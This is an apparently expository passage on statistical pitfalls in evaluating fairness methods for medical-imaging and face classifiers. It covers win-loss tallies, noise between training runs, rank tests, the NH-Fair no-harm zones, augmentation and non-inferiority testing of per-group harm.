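Recovering the missing figure does not always reveal whether a group is worse off. If the higher figure falls in a training run, the group that previously had the higher AUC is worse off. But a group may be worse off even if the higher figure rises, because the groups can trade places. Suppose ERM has AUCs of 80% for women and 82% for men, and a new model has 82.5% for women and 81% for men. The lower figure rises by a point, the higher figure rises by half a point, and the gap narrows from 2 to 1.5 points, but men lose a point.

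Such a swap happened in one of Tan and colleagues' three runs on the eye scans. Under ERM, group 1 had an AUC of 80.45% and group 2 had 82.02%. After the integer program gave group 1 its expert, group 1's AUC rose to 82.17%, while group 2's was unchanged. An average of worst-group AUCs over several runs can therefore mix two different groups. With three groups, as in the eye scans by race, the sum gives the highest group's AUC but not the middle group's.

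FairSDE's entry for the eye scans by sex combines results from two versions of the method. The worst-group AUC of 81.20% comes from the greedy rule, and the gap of 1.81 points comes from the integer program. Either rule alone would also have won both comparisons, though the greedy rule narrowed the average gap only from 2.36 to 2.34 points. The chest X-rays by sex also have two overall AUCs, one for each rule, so adding the worst-group AUC to the gap may again mix the two versions.

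Five of the medical comparisons involve two groups, so, with these reservations, we can count how often each method raised both figures and narrowed the gap. CFL did this in two comparisons. Adversarial training, GroupDRO, fair influential sampling and decoupled classifiers each did it in one, and FSCL+ and FIN did it in none. FairSDE did it in all four comparisons that can be checked from the figures, although for skin lesions by age the higher figure rose by only 0.02 points.

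If fairness means worst-group performance, which allows the gap to widen, CFL and fair influential sampling pass three times each and FSCL+ passes twice. FairSDE therefore still comes first when the count follows the criterion more closely, but the methods behind it rank differently. GroupDRO has the second-best fairness tally but passes only once.

### Why overall AUC is a poor guide to harm

Because overall AUC also compares patients across groups, it can rise even when every group's own AUC falls. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write it as a weighted sum:

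$$\text{AUC} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p_a\, q_b\, P\big(S^{+}_{a} > S^{-}_{b}\big)$$

Here $p_a$ is group $a$'s share of all positive cases and $q_b$ is group $b$'s share of all negative cases. $S^{+}_{a}$ is the score of a random positive case from group $a$, and $S^{-}_{b}$ is the score of a random negative case from group $b$. The terms with $a = b$ are the AUCs within each group, and the other terms are the cross-group comparisons.

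Suppose two groups have equal shares of positive and negative cases, and all four AUC terms are 80%. A new model that lowers both groups' own AUCs to 79% but raises both cross-group terms to 83% has an overall AUC of 81%. This would count as a utility win, although the new model is worse at ranking patients within each group.

The cross-group terms noticeably affect the real results. On the chest X-rays by race, ERM's overall AUC of 82.28% is higher than its AUC for either racial group, so the cross-group comparisons must be raising it. These comparisons also deserve particular attention when each group has its own model, because the scores being compared then come from different models.

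Kallus and Zhou found that measuring AUC within each group can hide a disparity between groups. They trained a model on data about American defendants to score how likely people were to avoid a violent reoffence. The AUC was 73.7% for Black defendants and 70.1% for white defendants, which suggests a small advantage for Black defendants. But the model ranked a Black non-reoffender above a white violent reoffender only 60.4% of the time, while it ranked a white non-reoffender above a Black violent reoffender 81.3% of the time. A group's own AUC also misses this kind of harm when a hospital uses one ranked list to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

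### The size of a win

A gain counts as one win whatever its size. For example, fair influential sampling raised worst-group AUC from 81.70% to 81.71% on the chest X-rays grouped by race, while decoupled classifiers raised it by 3.7 points on the eye scans grouped by sex.

As a result, the tally doesn't show how well decoupled classifiers did on the eye scans. When patients were grouped by sex, these classifiers reached about 84% for the lower-scoring group and 85% for the higher-scoring one, while FairSDE with the greedy rule averaged 81.2% and 83.5%. Both methods get three wins out of three for this comparison, but a clinic whose patients resembled those in Harvard-GF would have good reason to prefer the decoupled classifiers, even though they did badly on skin lesions.

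Counting wins also gives every dataset the same weight, even though the chest X-ray test set has about 5,100 images and the eye-scan test set has 900. *Validating the Validation* (2019) reanalyses a large comparison of models for predicting the biological activity of chemical compounds. It argues that counting wins gives a small, noisy dataset as much influence as a large one and discards most of the information about uncertainty.

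### Noise in the results

Tan and colleagues report the standard deviation over their three training runs in an appendix. On the chest X-rays by race, ERM's gap is 0.44 ± 0.32 points and FairSDE's is 0.26 ± 0.17, which counts as a win for FairSDE. If we treat the runs as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change goes from 0.84 points narrower to 0.48 points wider.

The ERM results also indicate noise. ERM ignores sensitive attributes, so its overall AUC on a given collection should not depend on how the researchers later divide the patients. For the chest X-rays, it is 82.28% in both comparisons. For the eye scans, it is 81.60% in the comparison by sex and 82.59% in the comparison by race, presumably because of separate training runs or different settings. This difference of 0.99 points is larger than FairSDE's gain over ERM in either comparison, which was at most 0.71 points by sex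 and 0.24 by race. FairSDE's best overall AUC in the comparison by sex, 82.31%, is lower than ERM's in the comparison by race.

Gaps between groups are especially hard to interpret because common measures of disparity overstate them on average, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. A gap cannot be negative, so random error in the groups' results tends to create one where none exists. If two groups have the same true AUC, and each is measured with a standard error of 0.5 points and independent, normally distributed errors, the measured gap will average about 0.56 points. With the same errors, a true gap of one point will average about 1.05 points when measured. A method that completely removed this one-point gap would therefore appear, on average, to have removed only about half of it.

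The problem grows when groups are small or numerous. Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance between groups instead of the gap, because its bias has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{measured variance}\big] = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s result. An analyst can estimate the last term and subtract it. Bootstrapping, the usual way to get an interval by resampling the data, adds more noise, which needs a second correction. When Lum and colleagues applied both corrections to a model trained on the Adult census data, disparities that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

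Papers in this field usually base their claims on average scores. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. More than 80% claimed that a new method outperformed other methods, but only 13% of the papers on classification tested whether the difference was statistically significant. They then estimated the probability that each paper's top method was not really better than the runner-up, given the difference in accuracy, the size of the test set and how often two such models are typically right about the same cases. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and above 30% in 58%.

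Papers seldom report the overlap between models, so they estimated it from other data, and the conclusion held when they varied the estimate. Their analysis covers whole test sets. Results for a single demographic group are noisier still because they rest on fewer cases.

### How many independent wins?

A long run of small wins can still be good evidence, even if each one could be due to chance. The standard way to judge such a run is the sign test, which Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, describes for exactly this purpose. If two methods are equally good, each should win about half the time, like heads and tails. The probability that one of them wins at least $w$ out of $n$ comparisons is then

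$$p = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=w}^{n}\binom{n}{k}$$

When a method wins all $n$ comparisons, this is $1/2^n$. The test requires no assumption about the scale of the scores, so it can combine AUC on X-rays with accuracy on faces. But it requires the comparisons to be independent, and the result for FairSDE depends heavily on what counts as one comparison. The intervals in the last column use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

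| Unit counted | Record | p | 95% interval for the true share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each medical fairness result | 12–0 | 0.0002 | 76–100% |
| Each medical dataset and attribute | 6–0 | 0.016 | 61–100% |
| Each medical dataset | 3–0 | 0.125 | 44–100% |
| Each dataset, medical or face | 5–0 | 0.031 | 57–100% |

The twelve fairness results are far from independent. The gap is the higher AUC minus the lower one, so a method that raises the lower AUC without changing the higher one wins on both the gap and the lower AUC. The six pairs of dataset and attribute also overlap, because they include the same patients grouped once by sex and again by race. The chest X-ray comparisons appear to share the same ERM models, since the mean and standard deviation of overall AUC are identical. If those models happened to be poor, FairSDE would have an easier task in both comparisons.

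McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook on reviewing medical evidence, allow only one outcome from each study or other independent unit into such a count. By that standard, FairSDE has three wins and no losses on the medical datasets. If the methods were equally good, FairSDE would win all three one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125, the lowest that three datasets can give. Winning on every dataset gives a p-value below 0.05 only when there are at least five, and FairSDE reaches five only if the two face collections are included.

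Demšar advises against counting only the wins that are statistically significant on their own dataset. If one method beat another on a thousand independent datasets, always by an insignificant margin, the evidence in its favour would be overwhelming, but the count of significant wins would be zero. McKenzie and Brennan similarly call the practice unacceptable because it treats a study that was too small to detect a benefit as if it had found none.

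Even a valid sign test shows only whether a method usually beats the baseline, whereas the no-harm constraint allows no losses at all. With ten independent datasets, nine wins and one loss give a p-value of 0.011. A developer could report this as a significant improvement even if the one loss were a ten-point drop for older patients. Rank tests also take into account how the differences rank in size, but they have the same limitation.

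### A table of changes for each group

The remedy is to report what the constraint is about, namely the change for each group, with an interval around it. Tan and colleagues publish enough detail to do this for one comparison, the eye scans by sex, where they list both groups' AUCs in all three runs. The changes from ERM, in percentage points of AUC with 95% intervals, are:

| Selection rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
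|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | +0.66 (−1.6 to +3.0) | +0.63 (−1.0 to +2.3) | −0.03 (−2.1 to +2.1) |
| Integer program | +0.66 (−1.6 to +3.0) | 0 (kept ERM in every run) | −0.56 (−2.4 to +1.3) |

This comparison counts as three wins out of three in the tally, but the improvement is only probable and small, and with three runs it cannot be distinguished from a loss of a point or more. The greedy rule lowered group 2's AUC in the first run, from 83.80% to 83.66%. The integer program comes closer to guaranteeing no harm to group 2, but only because it never gave that group a new model.

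The intervals assume that the run-to-run differences follow a normal distribution, which is impossible to confirm with three runs. They are wide mainly because there are so few runs. With ten runs and the same spread, the interval for group 1 would shrink from ±2.3 points to about ±0.7. The intervals also cover only the randomness of training and leave out the additional uncertainty from testing on a sample of 900 patients.

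A table like this for all the medical results would need only 13 rows, one for each group in each comparison. Each row should also give the number of patients and the number of positive cases, since a group's AUC is unreliable when it has few positive or few negative cases. Tan and colleagues partly do this in their 2026 benchmark by sorting models according to whether each group gained or lost against ERM. This shows when a group is harmed, which a win-loss count can hide, but it treats a change of 0.01 points the same as a change of five points.

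## Comparing fairness methods with a well-tuned baseline

Whether a method is found to harm any group depends on how strong the ERM baseline is. On HAM10000, FairSDE reached AUCs of 76.0% and about 88.2% for the two age groups, no lower than its own ERM baseline for either. In the NH-Fair benchmark, where Tan and colleagues used pretrained weights and a long search for good settings, plain ERM reached 84.7% and 88.8%. Compared with that baseline, FairSDE leaves both groups worse off, one of them by almost nine points.

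FairSDE could also start from pretrained weights, so this doesn't settle how good the method is. But a poorly trained baseline sets such a high limit on each group's risk that any general improvement in training, such as a better step size, can bring every group below it.

### Choosing among trained models

A developer who tunes ERM ends up with many models and has to pick one. Suppose three candidates have these accuracies on data in which 71% of patients are younger, as in HAM10000:

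| Candidate | Younger | Older | Overall | Distance from (90%, 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 86.8% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 85.7% | 4.0 |

The usual rule picks candidate 1, which has the highest overall accuracy. A rule based on worst-group accuracy picks candidate 3. A third rule defines an ideal point from the best accuracy any candidate achieved for each group, here 90% and 85%. It picks candidate 2, which is closest to that point.

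*MEDFAIR* tested these three rules on ERM models for medical images. Selecting models by a worst-group rule instead of overall AUC significantly improved the average rank on worst-group AUC, from about 2.5 to about 1.5 out of three, with no significant loss in overall AUC. A developer can therefore help the worst-served group by changing only how they choose among ordinary models. Of the 17 earlier papers that the benchmark reviewed, five did not specify a selection rule, and one reported the best test result for each metric.

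The benchmark then used the worst-group rule to compare ERM with ten other methods. It covered ten collections, ranging from 110 brain scans to about 371,000 chest X-rays, and involved training more than 7,000 models. No method was significantly better than ERM on worst-group AUC, the gap or overall AUC. This also held on images from a different source, such as another hospital's X-rays. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps and ignores sensitive attributes, ranked first on both worst-group and overall AUC. It consistently improved results for all groups but sometimes widened the gap.

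Like the win-loss tallies, these rankings leave out the better-served group's own result. NH-Fair includes it.

### The design of NH-Fair

NH-Fair covers seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 200,000 | Wavy hair | Sex |
| UTKFace | 23,000 | Sex | White or non-white |
| FairFace | 100,000 | Ethnicity, in seven classes | Sex |
| Facet | 30,000 | Whether a face is visible | Sex |
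| HAM10000 | 10,000 | Malignant skin lesion | Age |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 17,000 | Malignant skin condition | Lighter or darker skin |
| Waterbirds | 11,000 | Water bird or land bird | Water or land background |

Tan and colleagues measured performance by AUC on the two medical datasets and by accuracy on the others. They compared ERM with 13 methods, including decoupled classifiers, GroupDRO, fair influential sampling, the contrastive method FSCL and a form of adversarial training called LAFTR. The other methods were:

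- RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images, for example by rotating or shifting them
- Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels
- resampling, which balances the groups in the training data
- Bias Mimicking, which samples the data so that every class has the same mix of groups
- GapReg and MCDP, which penalise differences between groups during training
- DFR, which retrains only the final layer on balanced data
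- OxonFair, which adjusts a trained model to meet a fairness target

The researchers tried 100 to 200 settings on each dataset for most methods and averaged the final results over five runs. The whole benchmark took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

They chose the ERM baseline by the third rule above. If $p_a(h)$ is model $h$'s performance on group $a$ and $p_a^*$ is the best that any ERM candidate achieved for that group, the baseline is

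$$h_{\text{erm}} = \arg\min_h \sqrt{\sum_a \big(p_a^* - p_a(h)\big)^2}$$

Each model trained by another method then falls into one of four zones:

| Zone | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group | Model selected from the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Gains | Gains | Smallest gap |
| Sub-optimal | Gains | Loses | Smallest gap |
| Degradation | Loses | Loses | Closest to the baseline |
| Unwanted | Loses | Gains | None |

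The researchers choose one model to represent each method. If any of the method's models is in the optimal zone on the validation data, they choose one of those. If not, they look in the sub-optimal zone and then in the degradation zone.

The choice of baseline affects what counts as harm. In the invented example, a model with accuracies of 89% and 85% improves on candidate 2 for both groups but is worse than candidate 1 for younger patients. Similarly, on Facet, RandAugment scored 68.72% for the better-served sex, a small gain over the chosen baseline (68.56%) but a small loss compared with the ERM model selected by overall accuracy (69.05%).

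### Most methods fall behind, and validation results do not last

On the test data, the selected models ended up in these zones:

| Method | Both gain | Only the disadvantaged gain | Both lose | Only the advantaged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Bias Mimicking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| LAFTR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| DFR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
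| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| MCDP | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| OxonFair (six datasets) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair influential sampling | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

With RandAugment excluded, fairness methods most often left both groups worse off than the tuned baseline did. Both groups lost in 39 of the 83 cases and both gained in 22.

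Results were better in validation than in testing. DFR was in the optimal zone on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in testing. FSCL fell from six datasets to four, and MCDP from four to two. Across all methods, the test zone matched the validation zone in just over half the cases.

Such a drop is to be expected after a long search. Suppose a method is no better than ERM, and chance alone puts one model in four into the optimal zone on the validation data. If a developer trains ten such models independently, the probability that at least one lands there is 94%. The selection rule will pick that model, but its advantage came from chance and will not carry over to new images.

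### What the rank tests can detect

Both benchmarks check their results with two tests based on ranks. The researchers rank the methods on each dataset, with 1 for the best, and average each method's ranks. The Friedman test asks whether the averages differ more than they would if all the methods were equally good. If they do, the Nemenyi test asks which pairs differ. With $k$ methods and $N$ datasets, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

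$$CD = q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ grows with the number of methods, to allow for the many pairs being compared. Tan and colleagues leave out OxonFair, which cannot handle FairFace's seven classes, so $k$ is 13 including ERM. With seven datasets and a 5% significance level, the critical difference is about 6.9 places, more than half of the largest possible difference of 12.

Ranking the methods by their published worst-group averages gives RandAugment an average rank of 3.3 and ERM 6.0. The Friedman test on these ranks is only just significant (p ≈ 0.04). Two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least 6.9 apart, and no method is that far from ERM. The only significant difference is between RandAugment and fair influential sampling, whose average rank is 10.7.

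A non-significant result from a test this weak does not show that the methods are equal to ERM. RandAugment had higher overall performance than ERM on all seven datasets, which would have a probability of 1 in 128 if the two were equally good. However, RandAugment stands out because it was the best of 13 methods. If all 13 were no better than ERM and their results were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance that at least one would beat ERM on all seven datasets.

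### Random augmentation under each fairness measure

Tan and colleagues write that augmentation "consistently delivers parity gains without sacrificing utility". Their results support the claim about utility better than the claim about parity. The table shows the change from ERM to RandAugment, and the higher figure is calculated by adding the gap to the lower one.

| Dataset | Lower group | Higher group | Gap (points) |
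|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.76% → 83.89% | 90.52% → 90.69% | 6.76 → 6.80 |
| UTKFace | 91.78% → 92.19% | 94.04% → 94.53% | 2.26 → 2.34 |
| FairFace | 66.34% → 67.69% | 67.21% → 69.13% | 0.87 → 1.44 |
| Facet | 64.25% → 64.94% | 68.56% → 68.72% | 4.31 → 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | 84.68% → 84.67% | 88.79% → 89.66% | 4.11 → 4.99 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 88.39% → 90.15% | 91.31% → 92.66% | 2.92 → 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | 84.20% → 84.52% | 87.07% → 87.66% | 2.87 → 3.14 |

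Whether augmentation improves fairness depends on the measure. It improves worst-group performance on six datasets and leaves it practically unchanged on HAM10000. It narrows the gap between groups only on Facet and Fitzpatrick17k, and widens it on the other five. Equalized odds improves on four datasets, stays the same on one and gets worse on two. Demographic parity improves on five and gets worse on two.

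Many of these changes are no larger than the variation between training runs. If the five runs are treated as independent, the gain for the lower group is statistically significant only on FairFace and Fitzpatrick17k. None of the seven changes in the gap is significant, so the results neither establish that augmentation widens gaps nor support the claim that it narrows them.

FSCL does better if fairness means a smaller gap between groups. It raised both figures and narrowed the gap on five datasets, while no other method did so on more than two. Only four of its results are in the optimal zone in the official tally, possibly because the groups switched rank in some runs. FSCL also made both groups worse off on CelebA and FairFace. Developers therefore have some reason to try FSCL if they want smaller gaps, but more reason to choose augmentation if they mainly want to avoid harm.

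Augmentation probably helps by reducing variance, since a network trained on many distorted versions of each image is less able to memorise its training cases. It needs no sensitive attributes during training, although the selection rule uses them on the validation data. It increased computing time by about 2% on average, compared with 46% for LAFTR. Tan and colleagues left out colour distortions because they could hide information about skin type.

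### How well tuned was the baseline?

In the main comparison, the search for good ERM settings covered two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training, and a single batch size, the number of images the network processes before each adjustment. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues tried two more optimisers, AdamW and Adagrad, and five other batch sizes. On four datasets, at least one of these alternatives gave a better result for the lower group than RandAugment did:

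| Dataset | Alternative ERM setting | ERM, lower and higher group | RandAugment, lower and higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Batches of 64 | 92.53%, 94.27% | 92.19%, 94.53% |
| HAM10000 | Batches of 64 | 86.08%, 89.87% | 84.67%, 89.66% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | AdamW | 90.45%, 92.56% | 90.15%, 92.66% |
| Waterbirds | Adagrad | 87.10%, 88.45% | 84.52%, 87.66% |

With these models as baselines, RandAugment would fall outside the optimal zone on all four datasets. It would make both groups worse off on HAM10000 and Waterbirds, and only the disadvantaged group on the other two. The comparison favours ERM because the ERM settings were chosen after seeing their test results, and RandAugment might also improve with the new settings. Several of the differences are also smaller than the variation between runs. Even so, a claim that nobody was harmed is not robust if changing the batch size can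 reverse it.

The other methods' successes have the same weakness. About two-thirds of the cases where one of them raised both figures come from Fitzpatrick17k and Waterbirds, where changing the optimiser improved ERM's result for the lower group by two to three points. Tan and colleagues are also cautious about Waterbirds because its groups are backgrounds instead of people, and they suspect that a misleading background is easier to correct for than differences between demographic groups.

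They also measured which settings matter most for ERM. The optimiser caused more variation than batch size or network depth in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. They therefore recommend tuning the optimiser and its step size first. Pretrained weights usually raised overall performance, especially on small datasets, but did not consistently narrow the gap.

Augmentation could count as part of tuning ERM, since it uses the same loss function and no fairness constraint. Other fairness methods would then have to beat ERM with augmentation. In a small test on UTKFace, Tan and colleagues combined RandAugment with GroupDRO. The lower-accuracy group scored 92.17%, almost the same as with RandAugment alone, while the higher-accuracy group fell from 94.53% to 93.77%. They count this result as fairness without harm relative to plain ERM, but 93.77% is slightly below plain ERM's 94.04% for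 that group.

### Large vision-language models

Gaps might be smaller in larger models trained on more varied data. Tan and colleagues tested 12 large vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in words. The models had 4 billion to 109 billion parameters and were not trained on the benchmark tasks. They date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current systems.

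Averaged over the five non-medical datasets, the largest model in each family was more accurate than the smallest, but the gap did not shrink consistently:

| Family, smallest to largest model | Average accuracy | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 to 34 billion parameters | 68% → 71% | 3.9 → 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 to 72 billion | 77% → 78% | 2.9 → 3.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 to 27 billion | 67% → 76% | 10.5 → 3.2 |
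| Llama, 11 to 109 billion | 75% → 79% | 10.1 → 5.1 |

Compared with the ERM baseline group by group, the vision-language models had mixed results. On UTKFace, the largest Gemma model raised the lower group accuracy from 91.8% to 96.9% and narrowed the gap between groups from 2.3 points to 0.9. Both groups gained, although some of the test images may have been in the model's training data. On CelebA, every vision-language model was less accurate than ERM for the worse-served sex. The largest LLaVA model was right only 45% of the time for that sex, with a gap of 21 points between the sexes, yet it scored 97% on equalized odds. Tan and colleagues excluded the two medical datasets from this comparison because the models did not provide the reliable probabilities needed for AUC.

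### Removing group information from the representation

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason why fair representation learning, the family of methods that includes adversarial training, often fails to beat ERM. They divide an image's features into those caused by the disease, $X_Z$, and those related to the group, $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if $X_A$ adds nothing to the prediction of the label once $X_Z$ is known.

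They then define two goals, where $R$ is a representation and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$\text{Effective:} \quad I(A; R_{\text{erm}}) > I(A; R_{\text{fair}}) = 0 \quad \text{in the training data}$$

$$\text{Harmless:} \quad I(Y; R_{\text{fair}}) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A) \quad \text{in the test data}$$

The first means that ERM would have encoded the group but the fair method does not. The second means that the fair representation keeps everything in the image that helps predict the label.

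The proof assumes that ERM encodes only useful information. If ERM encodes the group, $X_A$ must therefore help predict the label in the training data, so those data are biased. But a representation without $X_A$ can be harmless only if $X_A$ does not help predict the label in the test data. These conditions cannot both be true when the training and test data come from the same distribution, so no fair representation can then be both effective and harmless.

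"Harmless" here refers to the whole population, while the no-harm constraint applies to each group. If risk is measured by log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, an ideal model with less information about the label has a higher average loss, so at least one group must be worse off than under ideal ERM. The theorem does not identify which group is worse off or by how much. If risk is measured by the error rate, there may be no harm at all, because losing information does not always change a decision.

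The paper's experiments come closer to a per-group test. Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on 11 combinations of medical dataset and sensitive attribute, and compared each group's accuracy with its accuracy under empirical risk minimization (ERM). When training and test images came from the same distribution, an adversarial method was worse than or about equal to ERM for both groups in all 11 combinations.

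They then damaged the training data for one group by removing cases, corrupting images or changing labels, and tested on undamaged data. The adversarial method helped mainly when the images were corrupted and a network could easily tell the groups apart. In that case, the group with corrupted images gained accuracy, while the other group's accuracy stayed about the same. When the groups were hard to tell apart, both usually lost accuracy. Removing information about the group can therefore help when a developer has good reason to think that the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is used.

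NH-Fair uses test data from the same source as the training data, except for Waterbirds, yet LAFTR was in the optimal zone three times. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes an ideal ERM model. A real network can miss useful features that a different training method may happen to find, but a better optimiser might find them too.

### Hypervolume and a tolerance on overall accuracy

Developers can vary the strength of a fairness penalty, so each method produces a range of models. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2026) compares whole ranges. It studies networks whose final layer adds up contributions from many features. Two groups can have similar average scores even if individual features contribute very differently, because the differences cancel out. Some existing penalties reduce differences between the groups' scores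 or error rates, and the paper adds a second penalty on the differences in each feature's contribution.

They measure each range by its hypervolume. Each model is a point whose coordinates are its balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) and its equalized-odds difference, where lower is better. A model covers the rectangle between its point and a reference point with 50% balanced accuracy and an equalized-odds difference of 1, the largest possible. The hypervolume is the area that the models cover together.

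For example, a model with a balanced accuracy of 75% and a difference of 0.10 covers an area of 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225. A second model with a balanced accuracy of 73% and a difference of 0.02 adds 0.23 × 0.08 = 0.018, for a total of 0.243.

Özbulak and colleagues trained 960 models on HAM10000 (grouped by sex) and Harvard-GF (grouped by race). Adding the second penalty increased hypervolume in all six comparisons, by 1.5% to 10.6%, and all six 95% confidence intervals were above zero. On HAM10000, hypervolume was 0.225 for ERM and 0.254 to 0.262 for the methods with both penalties.

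Adding a model can never reduce the area covered, which favours methods with more settings. The methods with two penalties each had 25 combinations of penalty strengths, those with one penalty had five strengths, and ERM had one setting. ERM also used a fixed training recipe, so the study does not show how much a search for better settings would reduce its deficit.

Özbulak and colleagues also ran a test that resembles a no-harm constraint. From each range, they picked the model and threshold with the smallest equalized-odds difference among those with overall balanced accuracy at most one point below the best ERM result. The differences were 9% to 39% smaller with the second penalty than without it, and balanced accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. But they picked these models using the test data, so the improvements may be smaller for new patients.

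Like the overall accuracy check in fair influential sampling, this limit does not protect each group separately. If two groups had equal sizes and equal disease rates, one could lose four points of balanced accuracy while the other gained two, and the overall figure would fall by the permitted one point. Özbulak and colleagues do not report balanced accuracy for each sex or racial group, so readers could not detect such a loss.

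## How much data it takes to show that no group is harmed

A developer who finds no sign of harm to a group has not shown that the group is safe, because a real loss can be too small to distinguish from chance. Suppose 300 test patients belong to one group, and the ERM model and a new model disagree about 30 of them. The new model is wrong about 18 of the 30, and the ERM model is wrong about the other 12. The new model therefore makes six more errors, and its accuracy for the group is 2 percentage points lower. Whether the new model passes depends on what the developer assumes before looking at the data.

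### Assuming no harm until the data show it

Ustun and colleagues check their trees of models with an exact version of McNemar's test. The null hypothesis is that a group's assigned model is at least as accurate for that group as the alternative. The calculation is the same as in the sign test, but it counts patients on whom the two models disagree instead of datasets. If the new model is the assigned one and is wrong in 18 of 30 disagreements, the p-value is the probability of at least 18 heads in 30 coin tosses, which is 0.18. Ustun and colleagues discard a tree only if the p-value is below 0.10, so the new model passes.

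The model would fail at that level only if it were wrong in at least 20 of the 30 disagreements, which would make the group 3.3 points worse off. If it is actually wrong in 60% of disagreements, as in the example, a test with 30 disagreements will detect the harm only 29% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 1,100 patients. Harm is therefore easiest to miss in small groups, whose separate models are also the most likely to be poor.

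Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. In a tree with $K$ groups and $M$ models, comparing each group's model with the pooled model and the other groups' models takes $K \times M$ tests. The tree for the income data has 12 groups and 9 models, so it needs 108 tests. If every model were exactly as accurate as its alternatives, testing at a 10% significance level would still produce up to 11 false alarms on average. The tests therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and here lowers it from 10% to about 0.09%.

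The correction prevents false alarms but makes the test miss more real harm. At the 0.09% level, the new model in the example would fail only if it were wrong about at least 24 of the 30 patients, a loss of at least 6 points. When a test's starting assumption is no harm, testing more groups makes it easier for each group's model to pass.

### Requiring evidence that harm is small

In a footnote, Ustun and colleagues mention a reversed test that keeps the pooled model unless the data show that a group's own model is better. (The footnote prints the same model on both sides of the inequality, evidently by mistake.) They suggest this test for settings where the groups' data may all come from the same distribution. In the example, the reversed test gives a p-value of 0.90, so the group would keep the old model.

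The reversed test asks for more than the no-harm constraint does. A new model that is exactly as accurate as the old one satisfies the constraint, but it would fail this test at least 90% of the time at a 10% level. Drug trials deal with the same problem through non-inferiority testing. The researcher states a margin $\tau$, the largest loss that would still be acceptable, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the true loss is at least that large:

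$$H_0: \; R_a(h) - R_a(h_{\text{erm}}) \ge \tau$$

If the new model alone is wrong about $b$ of the group's $n$ patients and the old model alone about $c$, the estimated loss and its standard error are

$$\hat{d} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In the example the loss is 2 points with a standard error of 1.8. A normal approximation gives these results:

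| Margin | p-value | Larger harm ruled out at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.71 | No |
| 2 points | 0.50 | No |
| 3 points | 0.29 | No |
| 5 points | 0.05 | Borderline |
| 6 points | 0.01 | Yes |

The data from the same 300 patients therefore show no significant evidence of harm but cannot rule out a loss of almost 5 points. If the old model had an error rate of 10%, a 5-point loss would raise it by half, to 15%. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any model would pass with a wide enough margin.

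The required sample grows with the inverse square of the margin. Suppose the two models are in truth equally accurate and disagree on 10% of patients. For an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level, a group needs roughly this many test patients:

| Margin | Patients needed in the group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 |
| 3 points | 690 |
| 2 points | 1,550 |
| 1 point | 6,200 |
| 0.5 points | 24,700 |

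The test portion of HAM10000 has about 290 photographs of older patients, enough for a margin of around 4.6 points under these assumptions. The number of patients needed is proportional to how often the two models disagree. A group that keeps its ERM model needs no test, because its predictions have not changed. If the new model makes different errors but is equally accurate overall, no finite sample can be expected to prove a margin of zero.

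Non-inferiority tests need no Bonferroni correction when the developer claims safety only if every group passes. If one group is harmed by more than the margin, the developer can make a false claim only if that group wrongly passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time however many other groups there are. Adding groups does make a true claim harder to establish. If four groups each have an 80% chance of passing, and their results are independent, all four pass only 41% of the time. For all four to pass 80% of the time, each group needs about a 95% chance of passing, which requires about 10,600 patients per group with a 1-point margin.

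These calculations also assume that nobody used the test patients to choose the model. The drop from validation to test results in the NH-Fair benchmark shows how misleading reused data can be.

### A sufficient number of people

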